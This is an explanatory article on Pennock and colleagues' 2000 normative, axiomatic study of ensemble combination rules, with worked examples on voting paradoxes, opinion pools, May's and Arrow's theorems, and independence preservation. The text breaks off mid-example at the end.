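# "A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms" (Pennock, Maynard-Reid, Giles and Horvitz, 2000)

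## Classifiers as voters and as experts

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models whose outputs a program merges into a single answer. In the 1990s, researchers compared the many ways of merging largely by experiment, counting errors on test data. In *A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms*, Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues (2000) instead borrowed axioms from the theory of voting and the statistics of expert opinion, and asked which ways of merging satisfy them.

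### Ensembles around 2000

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, often with a score or probability for each class. Dietterich (2002), in *Ensemble Learning*, gives the example of learning to pronounce the letter K. The input is the two letters before the K and the two after it, and the classes are "pronounced" (as in "desk") and "silent" (as in "knave"). Several classifiers may fit the training words equally well. An ordinary learning algorithm outputs one of them. An ensemble method keeps several and applies a combination rule, a function that turns their outputs into a single output.

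An ensemble gains accuracy when its classifiers err on different inputs. Suppose three classifiers each err independently on 30% of inputs. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens on 21.6% of inputs. In *Popular Ensemble Methods* (1999, posted online in 2011), Opitz and Maclin cite a proof that the expected error approaches zero as the ensemble grows, provided that errors are independent and each classifier is right more than half the time. They add that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Classifiers that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so much of the work of building an ensemble goes into making them differ.

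Bagging trains each classifier on its own random sample of the training set and gives every classifier one vote. To make a sample from N training examples, it draws N at random, putting each one back before the next draw. In Opitz and Maclin's hypothetical case with eight examples, one sample is 2, 7, 8, 3, 7, 6, 3, 1, so examples 3 and 7 appear twice and 4 and 5 are missing.

Boosting trains classifiers in sequence, each time emphasizing the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, all training examples start with equal weight. After training a classifier, the algorithm adds up the weights of the examples that the classifier got wrong to get a total, ε. It multiplies the weights of those examples by (1 − ε)/ε, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and trains the next classifier. In the final vote, each classifier has a weight of log((1 − ε)/ε).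 This weight is about 1.39 when ε is 0.2, about 0.41 when ε is 0.4, and zero when ε is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Opitz and Maclin tested bagging and boosting on 23 data sets, using decision trees and neural networks. Bagging was almost always more accurate than a single classifier. Boosting was sometimes much better than bagging and sometimes worse than a single classifier, particularly with neural networks. Noisy data seemed to be part of the reason for the worse results. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (2024) lists later uses of ensembles in deep learning, reinforcement learning and text generation with large language models.

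### The analogy

Bagging and boosting both combine classifiers by vote, and Dietterich describes an ensemble as a "committee". Pennock and colleagues built on this analogy by applying theorems from two literatures to ensembles. In one, a classifier corresponds to a voter, and in the other, to an expert.

| In an ensemble | In an election | In a panel of experts |
|---|---|---|
| classifier | voter | expert |
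| class | candidate | possible state of the world |
| scores for the classes | ranking of the candidates | probability distribution over states |
| combination rule | voting rule | opinion pool |

The view of classifiers as voters comes from social choice theory, which studies procedures for turning individual preferences into a collective one. The view of classifiers as experts comes from statistics, where Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, had already surveyed a sizeable body of work on merging expert opinions. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, point out that merging beliefs has the same formal structure as merging preferences, with possible worlds in place of alternatives and "more likely" in place of "preferred". Impossibility results about voting therefore tend to have counterparts for beliefs.

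The analogy between classifiers and voters is imperfect because an input usually has a true class, while an election need not have a correct winner, and because nobody owes a classifier fair treatment. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish procedural reasons for a pooling rule (the result should represent the individual opinions fairly) from epistemic ones (the result should reflect the evidence or track the truth). For classifiers, only the epistemic reasons seem relevant. So even if an axiom looks compelling for an electorate, applying it to classifiers requires a separate argument that combination rules which violate it discard or distort information.

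### What makes an examination normative

A normative examination judges a combination rule by the properties, called axioms, that it must have for all inputs, rather than by its accuracy on a test set. Dietrich and List give a simple example of what an axiom might require: if every individual probability for an event goes up, with all else equal, the pooled probability should not go down. After choosing a list of axioms, one works out which rules satisfy all of them. If a single family of rules does, the search is over. If several quite different families do, the list needs another axiom. If no rule does, at least one axiom has to go. This last outcome is common enough that Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, warn that "one can very rarely have it all".

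Users of classifiers want accuracy, which is easy to measure, but one reason to study combination rules through axioms is that an accuracy figure applies only to a particular data set. Opitz and Maclin found that boosting improved accuracy dramatically on some data sets and reduced it on others. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* takes the axiomatic approach on the grounds that the best combination rule probably varies from problem to problem. A theorem about a rule holds on every data set, but it has no direct bearing on error rates. A rule can satisfy every axiom on the list and still classify badly, for instance because all the classifiers it combines are poor.

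### A cycle among three classifiers

The best-known trouble with voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and it takes only three classifiers and three classes to reproduce. Suppose that, for some input, the classifiers give these probabilities:

| | class a | class b | class c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
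| Classifier 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When the classes are compared two at a time, a beats b by two to one, because classifiers 1 and 3 put a above b. Classifiers 1 and 2 put b above c, so b beats c by two to one. Classifiers 2 and 3 put c above a, so c beats a by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle and so don't rank the classes, even though each classifier's own ranking is consistent.

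This matters if the ensemble has to output one class. Suppose it holds a knockout in which two classes meet first and the winner faces the third. If a and b meet first, a wins and then loses to c. If b and c meet first, the final winner is a, and if c and a meet first, it is b. The class that sits out the first round always wins, so an arbitrary choice of schedule, rather than anything in the classifiers, determines the output.

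Averaging the probabilities avoids the cycle because numbers can always be ordered, but here it produces a tie, with each class averaging exactly one third. If classifier 1's probabilities change to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which leaves its ranking the same, the averages become roughly 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Now a wins, although two of the three classifiers still rank c above a. Unlike majority voting, averaging takes into account how far apart the probabilities are. Whether this is wise depends on whether a gap of 0.5 in one classifier's output means the same as a gap of 0.5 in another's.

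### Two opinion pools

Averaging is one instance of an opinion pool, a formula that merges several probability distributions into one. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, a paper that actually dates from 1999, describe two pools as the most common and best studied. Write P₁, …, Pₙ for the distributions of n classifiers and w₁, …, wₙ for their weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. The linear opinion pool is the weighted arithmetic average. For each class k,

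P(k) = w₁P₁(k) + w₂P₂(k) + … + wₙPₙ(k)

The logarithmic opinion pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

P(k) = P₁(k)^w₁ × P₂(k)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(k)^wₙ / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all the classes.

The two pools can give quite different results. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted classifiers, one giving the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.4. The linear pool gives that class 0.695. The logarithmic pool gives it about 0.89, because it multiplies the classifiers' ratios, and 0.99 to 0.01 is much further from even than 0.4 to 0.6. In the logarithmic pool, a single classifier with positive weight can also veto a class by giving it probability zero. If every class is vetoed, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, which is why Dietrich and List define the logarithmic pool only for distributions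 without zeros.

The linear pool is closer to ensemble practice. A classifier that outputs only a class label amounts to a distribution with all its probability on that class, and the linear pool of such distributions gives each class its share of the weighted vote. Bagging's and AdaBoost's votes are both linear pools once the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The logarithmic pool can't handle bare labels, because as soon as two classifiers with positive weight disagree, every class gets zero probability from at least one of them.

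### The paper and its claims

David M. Pennock, Pedrito Maynard-Reid II, C. Lee Giles and Eric Horvitz presented their paper at the Seventeenth International Conference on Machine Learning, held at Stanford University from June 29 to July 2, 2000 (ICML, *Seventeenth International Conference on Machine Learning*, 2000). It was scheduled for a session on ensemble methods on the first morning (ICML, *Schedule for Talks*, 2000) and appears on pages 735 to 742 of the proceedings. Judging by their other papers, Pennock and Giles worked at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, Horvitz at Microsoft Research, and Maynard-Reid in Stanford's computer science department.

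The account of the paper given here rests on its published abstract, which states the results but does not list the axioms, the proofs or the experimental figures. The theorems in the sections that follow are therefore the standard ones from the literature, and the paper's own versions may differ in wording and detail. In the abstract, Pennock and colleagues make these claims:

- With more than two classes, several properties that look harmless and desirable hold together only for a dictatorship, meaning a combination rule that always follows the same single classifier.
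- A weaker set of properties leaves only the weighted average.
- With two classes, there are axiomatic justifications for majority vote and for weighted majority.
- Even when every classifier reports that an attribute (a feature of the input) is probabilistically independent of the class, common ensemble algorithms often destroy that information.
- In experiments on stock market data, ensembles of classifiers exhibited canonical voting paradoxes.

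As the cycle above suggests, the case of two classes differs from the case of more than two. With two classes, there is only one pair to compare, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

Weighted voting can produce a dictatorship by accident. For example, an AdaBoost ensemble for a two-class problem might have four classifiers, one with an ε of 0.2 and three with an ε of 0.4. The first has a vote of about 1.39, while the other three have a combined vote of about 1.22. The ensemble's output therefore always matches the first classifier's, whatever the other three output.

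The paper was one of several in which Pennock applied axioms to aggregation in these years. His dissertation at the University of Michigan, *Aggregating probabilistic beliefs* (1999), covered combining beliefs through markets and graphical models, and his work with Wellman used axioms to study merging experts' beliefs. With Horvitz he turned to recommender systems in *Analysis of the Axiomatic Foundations of Collaborative Filtering* (1999). Collaborative filtering predicts what one user will like from the ratings of many others, so it also combines preferences, with the other users as voters. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles developed this into a conference paper, *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* (2000), and concluded that only "very restrictive" filtering functions are consistent with desirable aggregation properties. Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues also proposed a new filtering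 method in *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (2013), which dates from around 2000 but was archived later, and reported that it predicted movie ratings with a smaller average error than four existing algorithms.

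## Which combination rules satisfy which axioms

Pennock and colleagues make two claims about three or more classes, one leading to dictatorship and the other to the weighted average. Both have standard counterparts in social choice theory and statistics. The dictatorship result depends heavily on scale invariance, an axiom that many ensembles have no good reason to satisfy.

### Four axioms

A combination rule takes the classifiers' scores for an input and ranks the classes, possibly with ties. The ranking has to be consistent (if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c), and the rule has to produce one whatever the scores are. The impossibility result adds four axioms:

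- Unanimity: if every classifier puts one class above another, so does the ensemble.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the ensemble ranks two classes depends only on the classifiers' scores for those two.
- Scale invariance: the ensemble's ranking stays the same when all of one classifier's scores shift by a constant or stretch by a positive factor.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no classifier whose ranking of every pair of classes always becomes the ensemble's.

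Kenneth Arrow proved the original theorem in 1951 for voters who submit only rankings. With more than two alternatives, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can satisfy unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the theorem also applies to rankings of hypotheses by how believable they are, which is close to what classifiers produce. Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except consistent ranking, because it can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

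Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores instead of rankings does not avoid the impossibility result if each individual's scale is arbitrary. Scores contain more information than rankings, but Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the extra information always involves at least three alternatives. One can compare a classifier's gap between a and b with its gap between a and c, but independence forbids using c to rank a against b.

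Suppose a classifier scores a at 0.6 and b at 0.3. Dividing its scores by 30 and adding 0.49 turns them into 0.51 and 0.50. Under scale invariance, this makes no difference to the ensemble, so a lead of 0.3 has to count exactly as much as a lead of 0.01. The ensemble's ranking of a and b can then depend only on which classifiers put a higher and which put b higher.

### Why only a dictatorship is left

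Kedziora's *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* adapts the proof to ensembles. He replaces independence and scale invariance with one axiom, "model choice reversal", which says that the ensemble's choice between two classes cannot change unless at least one model reverses its ranking of them. He also requires that deleting a class the ensemble did not choose never changes its choice. An online retailer might want this from a recommender system so that it can drop a product without retraining. Kedziora proves that this requirement is equivalent to consistent ranking.

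The proof assumes that each classifier's scores can rank the classes in any order. It first shows that one classifier controls a single pair of classes, and then that this classifier controls every pair.

1. Start with every classifier putting a above b. By unanimity, the ensemble does too. Now reverse the classifiers one at a time. Once all of them put b above a, the ensemble must as well, so at some point it stops putting a above b. Call the classifier whose reversal causes this the pivotal classifier.
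2. Bring in a third class, c, and arrange the rankings as in the first row of the table below. The classifiers rank a and b as they did just before the pivotal reversal, so the ensemble puts a above b. All of them put b above c, so the ensemble does too. It therefore puts a above c.
3. Rearrange the rankings as in the second row. The classifiers now rank a and b as they did just after the pivotal reversal, so the ensemble puts b level with a or higher. They rank a and c as in step 2, so a is still above c. Hence b is above c. But only the pivotal classifier had to rank b above c, since the others could put those two in either order. It decides b over c on its own.
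4. Let the pivotal classifier rank a, b, c, and let all the others put b last. Everyone has a above b, and the pivotal classifier decides b over c, so the ensemble puts a above c whatever the others do with those two. Similarly, if the pivotal classifier ranks b, c, a and the others put c first, it decides b over a. Repeating these two moves covers every pair.

| Step | Classifiers reversed before the pivotal one | Pivotal classifier | Classifiers after it |
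|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b, c, a | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 3 | b and c in either order, then a | b, a, c | a, then b and c in either order |

### What averaging gives up

Averaging isn't a dictatorship, so it must violate something. Kedziora illustrates this with three decision trees that score three classes on two similar inputs:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input, class 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
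| First input, class 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3967 |
| First input, class 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2033 |
| Second input, class 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| Second input, class 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.4033 |
| Second input, class 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1967 |

The ensemble's output switches from class 1 to class 2, although no tree changes its ranking. On the first input, trees 1 and 2 favor class 1 by 0.06 and 0.05, which together is slightly more than tree 3's lead of 0.10 for class 2. On the second input, tree 1's lead shrinks to 0.04, so tree 3's lead exceeds the other two combined.

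Kedziora calls this instability, and it can make an ensemble hard to explain to a user. But if the scores are meaningful probabilities, tree 1 is less confident about the second input, and a rule that ignored this difference in confidence would discard evidence.

Simple plurality voting, in which each classifier votes for its top class, violates the same axiom. Suppose three of five classifiers vote for a and two for b. If two of a's supporters move c to the top but keep a above b, then a has one vote and b has two, so the ensemble ranks b above a even though three classifiers still rank a above b.

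A weighted average violates at least one axiom even if its weights are learned from data. If at least two weights are positive and none is negative, it violates model choice reversal for some scores. A negative weight violates unanimity, and a single nonzero weight makes the rule a dictatorship.

The theorem shows that troublesome scores exist, but not that they are common. Kedziora can guarantee that they arise for some actual input only if every combination of the models' possible scores arises for some input. Classifiers trained on overlapping data are unlikely to produce every combination.

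He also proves that the conflict vanishes if every model's ranking of the classes by probability converges on the true ranking as the training data grow without limit. Averaging then satisfies all the axioms, provided no two classes are exactly equally probable. This is because the models all rank the classes identically, so unanimity determines the order of every pair, and the same would hold if they agreed on a wrong ranking. The result is only limited reassurance, since an ensemble gains accuracy from classifiers that differ.

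### Scores on a common scale

Scale invariance seems to be the hardest of the four axioms to justify when the voters are classifiers. It suits uncalibrated scores, such as when one classifier outputs a distance from a decision boundary and another a count of votes, because the gaps between their scores are not comparable. But probabilities share a scale, at least in principle, because a class with a probability of 0.7 should be correct about 70% of the time.

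Shifting and stretching probabilities so that they still sum to one makes a classifier more or less confident. It can turn (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Scale invariance would require the ensemble to treat these two predictions alike, although the first is nearly certain and the second is close to a guess.

A weaker axiom allows each classifier's scores to be shifted by a different amount, but all scores must be scaled by the same factor. Differences between scores can then be compared across classifiers. Roberts reports a 1977 proof by d'Aspremont and Gevers that only weighted sums satisfy this axiom together with unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, though other considerations may break ties.

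Roughly, the argument is that each classifier's scores can shift freely, so only the gap between its scores for a and b can affect how the ensemble ranks them. Because the ranking is consistent, if one set of gaps puts a above b and another puts b above c, their sum must put a above c. A rule that meets this condition has to use a weighted sum of the gaps. If the rule must also treat all classifiers equally, only the plain sum is left. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, prove that this holds even if one considers only sets of utility functions that actually have a common unit.

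The choice of unit still matters, because dropping scale invariance without replacing it would also allow the logarithmic pool, which ranks classes by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their probabilities. Caradonna and Raines find a similar ambiguity in welfare economics, where one choice of unit leads to adding people's utilities and another to multiplying them. So an argument for the weighted average needs a reason to compare probabilities by their differences rather than their ratios.

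### The statistical route

Statisticians derive the weighted average, or linear pool, without using rankings. Pennock and Wellman cite a 1984 proof by Christian Genest that two properties together imply the linear pool. One is a version of unanimity for distributions, which requires the pool to return the classifiers' distribution if they all output the same one. The other is the marginalization property, which requires that merging classes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.

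For example, suppose two classifiers give the classes wolf, dog and cat probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and a user only wants to know whether the animal is a canine. The user can add the wolf and dog probabilities before or after pooling. With equal weights, the linear pool gives canine a probability of 0.55 in both cases. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.555 if the user adds them before pooling and about 0.525 if the user adds them after.

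The two properties lead to the linear form because, as *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) sets out, they imply that a single function turns the classifiers' probabilities for any event into the pooled probability. Wolf and dog exclude each other, so the probability of "wolf or dog" is the sum of their probabilities, both for each classifier and for the pool. The function must therefore give the same result whether the probabilities are added before or after it is applied. Since its values must also lie between zero and one, it can only be a weighted sum, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one.

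*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) criticizes the marginalization property with an example. Mr. X asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question may show that one of them deserves no weight, even on the first. A pool with fixed weights cannot use this information. The same objection applies to independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a classifier gives "penguin" a high probability for a photograph of a motorway, that is evidence about its reliability on every other class.

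The abstract by Pennock and colleagues does not show which route they took to the weighted average. Both routes allow a single classifier to have all the weight unless non-dictatorship is among the axioms. Dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, while the linear pool satisfies six, or seven with equal weights, so the number of axioms a rule satisfies is evidently a poor measure of its usefulness.

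### Two classes

The impossibility result does not hold when there are only two classes. Every step of the proof after the first needs a third class, and the independence axiom imposes no constraint because there are no other classes to exclude. Many combination rules satisfy the remaining axioms, so one must still choose among them.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority vote is the only rule for choosing between two classes that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, presents the theorem with three axioms. Anonymity means that exchanging the classifiers' votes doesn't change the output. Neutrality means that swapping the two classes in every vote swaps them in the output. Positive responsiveness means that if a class wins or ties and then gains a vote, it wins outright.

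*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches the proof, which can be illustrated with five classifiers. Suppose a has three votes and b has two, but the ensemble outputs b or a tie. By anonymity and neutrality, any class with two votes out of five must then win or tie. If one vote moves from a to b, a has two votes and should win or tie. But b has gained a vote, so by positive responsiveness b should win outright, which is a contradiction. When the votes split evenly, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

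Grossi shows that quota rules also qualify if the rule need only be monotonic, meaning that extra votes never hurt a class. A quota rule chooses a class only if that class reaches a fixed number of votes, set above half, and otherwise declares a tie. A hospital that sends ties to a doctor might prefer such a rule.

Of May's axioms, positive responsiveness is reasonable for any classifier that does better than chance. Neutrality is doubtful if one class is much rarer than the other, or if one kind of error is worse, as when missing a tumor is worse than a false alarm. Anonymity is hard to defend once some classifiers prove more accurate than others on test data.

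Giving up anonymity allows weighted majority, in which each classifier has its own number of votes, but it also allows other rules. Suppose nine classifiers form three groups of three, each group takes a majority vote, and the majority of groups wins. This rule is neutral and positively responsive, but four votes can beat five if two are in one group and two in another. No set of weights reproduces this rule. It treats all nine classifiers symmetrically, so if any weights worked, equal weights would too, and then five votes would always win. An axiomatic case for weighted majority therefore needs another condition.

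### Equal votes and accuracy

One reason to give voters unequal votes in an election is that some have more at stake. Classifiers have no stakes, so their weights have to come from their reliability. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves that simple majority vote minimizes errors when the two classes are equally likely and the classifiers err independently, are equally accurate, and do better than chance.

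When accuracies differ, the best rule is a weighted majority, a result that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A classifier that is right with probability p gets weight log(p/(1 − p)), its log-odds. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the rule by choosing, for each possible split of the votes, the answer of the group more likely to be right. Because the votes are independent, the odds multiply, so their logarithms add. AdaBoost's weights have the same form, with accuracy measured on the reweighted examples.

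Take three independent classifiers that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Majority vote is right in these cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The best one and exactly one other are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- Only the two weaker ones are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 79.2%, well below the 90% of the best classifier alone. The log-odds weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two small weights sum to only 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the best classifier, which makes the most accurate combination rule here a dictatorship. Even when both of the others disagree with the best classifier, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or four to one, in its favor. The two could outvote it only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

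Accuracy can conflict with other axioms too. A classifier that is right only 40% of the time has a log-odds weight of about −0.41, so its vote for a class counts against that class. This violates positive responsiveness, and an ensemble of only such classifiers would violate unanimity.

The log-odds rule requires knowing how accurate each classifier is, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states its optimality only for the case where the true accuracies are known and the votes are independent. When the accuracies are estimated from data, *Consistency of weighted majority votes* finds no optimal rule under a frequentist approach, but a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior distribution over the accuracies, yields one. Anonymity makes more sense when the accuracies are unknown. If nobody knows which of the three classifiers is the most accurate, following one at random is right 70% of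 the time on average, while majority vote is still right 79.2% of the time.

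## When every classifier agrees that an attribute is irrelevant

Classifiers can agree on how to rank the classes, and they can also agree that an attribute has no bearing on the class. According to the abstract by Pennock and colleagues, common ensemble algorithms often destroy this information.

Two events are independent if learning whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. Equivalently, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Independence preservation is the axiom that if two events are independent in every source's distribution, they must also be independent in the pooled distribution.

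### Averaging creates a dependence

Pennock and Wellman give an example with two events and two sources, which can be read as a spam-filtering problem. The attribute is whether a message arrived in the morning, and the class is whether it is spam. Source 1 gives both events a probability of 0.5. Source 2 gives "morning" 0.8 and "spam" 0.6. The events are independent in both distributions, so each source's probability for a combination is a simple product. With equal weights, the pools give:

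| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, spam | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
| Morning, not spam | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| Afternoon, spam | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Afternoon, not spam | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

(Pennock and Wellman print 0.41 as the linear pool's second figure, but the average of 0.25 and 0.32 is 0.285.)

In the linear pool, "morning" has a probability of 0.65, "spam" 0.55, and morning spam 0.365. If time of day and spam were independent, morning spam would have a probability of 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. The pooled probability of spam is about 0.56 for morning messages and 0.53 for afternoon ones, even though neither source's probability of spam varies with the time of day.

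This happens because the linear pool is equivalent to tossing a coin to pick a source and then drawing a message from that source's distribution. A morning message is more likely to have come from source 2, which also has the higher probability of spam. The arrival time is therefore evidence about whether the message is spam.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that an equal-weight average of two sources preserves independence only if the sources agree on the probability of at least one of the two events. Otherwise, by their algebra, the averaged joint probability differs from the product of the two averaged probabilities by a quarter of the product of the sources' disagreements on each event. Here the difference is 0.3 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0075. Averaging sources that nearly agree therefore creates only a very weak dependence.

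### The logarithmic pool and a third event

The logarithmic pool preserves independence in this example. It gives "morning" a probability of about 0.667 and "spam" about 0.551, and their product, 0.367, matches the pooled probability of "morning" and "spam" together in the table. Each source's probability for a combination is the product of a factor for arrival time and a factor for spam. The geometric average of such products equals the product of the factors' geometric averages, so the pooled distribution also splits into two factors.

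But Pennock and Wellman point out that the logarithmic pool generally loses the independence of two events if a third event depends on both. They give no figures for this case, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose both sources agree that "morning" and "spam" are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5. The third event is that the recipient opens the message. Both sources give this a probability of 0.5, except for morning spam, where source 1 gives 0.9 and source 2 gives 0.1.

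The geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3. For morning spam, "opened" and "not opened" each get 0.3, which adds up to 0.6. For every other combination of arrival time and class, they each get 0.5, which adds up to 1. Morning spam therefore loses weight, and after rescaling, the probability of spam is 0.375 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon. The disagreement about opening messages has made arrival time look like evidence about spam when it isn't. The linear pool would have preserved the independence here because the sources agree about arrival time and spam.

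### What the ensemble combines

These examples pool joint distributions, which cover the attribute as well as the class. Many classifiers, however, output only class probabilities for a given input. In the original example, source 1 would then output a spam probability of 0.5 and source 2 would output 0.6, whatever the arrival time. The average is 0.55 for both morning and afternoon messages, so spam is still independent of arrival time. This calculation is not from Pennock and colleagues, whose abstract does not specify what the ensembles in their result combine.

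If changing an attribute never changes any classifier's output, it cannot change the output of a combination rule that uses only those outputs. So for ordinary ensembles, the claim can only be about a weaker kind of irrelevance, where the attribute makes no difference on average over the other attributes.

Majority voting can destroy this weaker kind of irrelevance. Suppose three classifiers each flag a third of the morning messages and a third of the afternoon messages as spam. In the morning they all flag the same messages, but in the afternoon each flags a different third. A majority vote flags a third of the morning messages and none of the afternoon ones. The ensemble's rate therefore depends on the time of day, even though no single classifier's does. Averaging the votes without picking a winner would avoid this, since the average share of votes for spam is one third at both times.

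The same problem arises when developers try to make ensembles fair. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) train ensembles on medical images and can require every classifier to have nearly equal recall (the share of actual cases it detects) across demographic groups. The ensemble's recall can still be unequal, because some groups may gain more from voting than others. For example, suppose three classifiers each detect 70% of cases in two groups. If they miss the same cases in one group but err independently in the other, a majority vote detects 70% of cases in the first group and 78.4% in the second.

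Rystrøm and colleagues prove a limit on how far recall can diverge if, roughly speaking, the ensemble is more often confidently right than confidently wrong about the actual cases in each group. They also argue that the remaining gap is less worrying than most unfairness because some groups do better than expected and none do worse.

### An impossibility theorem and weaker axioms

For joint distributions, Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 theorem by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner. It concerns pools, such as the linear and logarithmic pools, in which the probability of a state (a complete description of what happened) depends, apart from rescaling, only on the probabilities that the sources give to that state. If there are at least five states, the only such pools that preserve every shared independence are dictatorships. The theorem therefore applies to three classes and a yes-or-no attribute,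 which have six states, but not to two yes-or-no events, which have four.

The logarithmic pool shows why the number of states matters. Two events are independent exactly when P(both) × P(neither) equals P(only the first) × P(only the second). With four states, each of these probabilities belongs to a single state, and the pool's geometric averaging preserves the equation. With a fifth state, at least one of them becomes a sum over two states, and geometric averaging does not preserve sums.

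Independence preservation is arguably too strong, because it also protects independences between contrived combinations of events that no modeler would care about. Pennock and Wellman therefore tried weaker versions:

- Preserve independence only between the basic events of the model, such as "morning", "spam" and "opened". This allows a pool that ignores the sources and gives every state the same probability. Adding unanimity excludes that pool, and again only dictatorships remain.
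- Preserve independence between basic events only if, for at least one source, they become dependent once one knows about other events. "Morning" and "spam" are an example, since they become dependent once one knows whether the recipient opened the message. The impossibility remains.
- Preserve independence between basic events only if it holds for every source whatever else one knows. The logarithmic pool satisfies this axiom along with unanimity and non-dictatorship.

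The logarithmic pool also preserves agreement that an attribute is irrelevant to the class given all the other attributes. This is probably the most useful kind of irrelevance for a classifier that sees all the attributes at once, because the classifier can do without that attribute. Averaging class probabilities preserves this agreement too.

Averaging class probabilities separately for each input also has a drawback, which Pennock and Wellman illustrate with another pair of sources. The result depends on which probabilities are used to describe the distributions. Source 1 gives "morning" a probability of 0.2, and spam a probability of 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon. Source 2 gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 for the same three probabilities. Averaging these figures gives morning spam a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same two distributions can also be described by the probability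 of spam and the probability of "morning" for spam and for other messages. Averaging those figures gives morning spam a probability of 0.333.

Pennock and Wellman prove that every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity has this inconsistency if it pools conditional probabilities separately. This is a serious problem for someone modeling the whole domain, but it matters less for classification, which only requires the probability of the class given the attributes.

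### Is the agreement worth preserving?

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that it is irrational to discard a shared judgment of irrelevance. In their example, one meteorologist gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.40 and gives a biased coin a probability of 0.2 of landing heads today. A second gives 0.55 and 0.6. Both agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their distributions, the probability of rain is about 0.51 after heads and 0.45 after tails. They should therefore be willing to pay a small fee to learn how the coin landed before forecasting the weather, which is absurd.

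Others see little harm in losing independence. According to Elkin and Wheeler, Lehrer and Wagner argued in 1983 that violating it has "negligible epistemic significance". Genest and Wagner took their own theorem as a reason to reject the independence axiom.

Bradley and colleagues take a position in between. They would preserve an independence if it rests on a shared view of what causes what, as with the coin and the rain. But sources can also agree on an independence for incompatible reasons, which we cannot detect from the probabilities alone. Bradley and colleagues therefore propose that a group first settle the causal relations and then pool probabilities within that structure.

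Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, also avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the group has already agreed on a network of dependencies. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that suitably restricted pooling can preserve the independence of any fixed, finite set of variables. The simplest equivalent for an ensemble is to remove an attribute before training if there is good reason to think it irrelevant.

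### Where the sources' beliefs come from

A year after the ensemble paper, Maynard-Reid, who co-wrote it, objected to this way of judging pools in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (Maynard-Reid and Chajewska, 2001). Maynard-Reid and Chajewska complain that the properties people demand of pools often rest on "little more than intuition". They argue that one cannot tell which properties are appropriate without an account of how the sources formed their beliefs.

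In their account, each source learns from its own sample of data. For instance, several doctors may each have learned about a disease from their own patients. The ideal pool is the distribution that someone would learn from all the data combined. The doctors no longer remember individual cases, so pooling means reconstructing this distribution from what they learned.

Maynard-Reid and Chajewska show with a small example that the ideal pool can violate independence preservation. Two sources each observe six cases, recording whether a and b are present:

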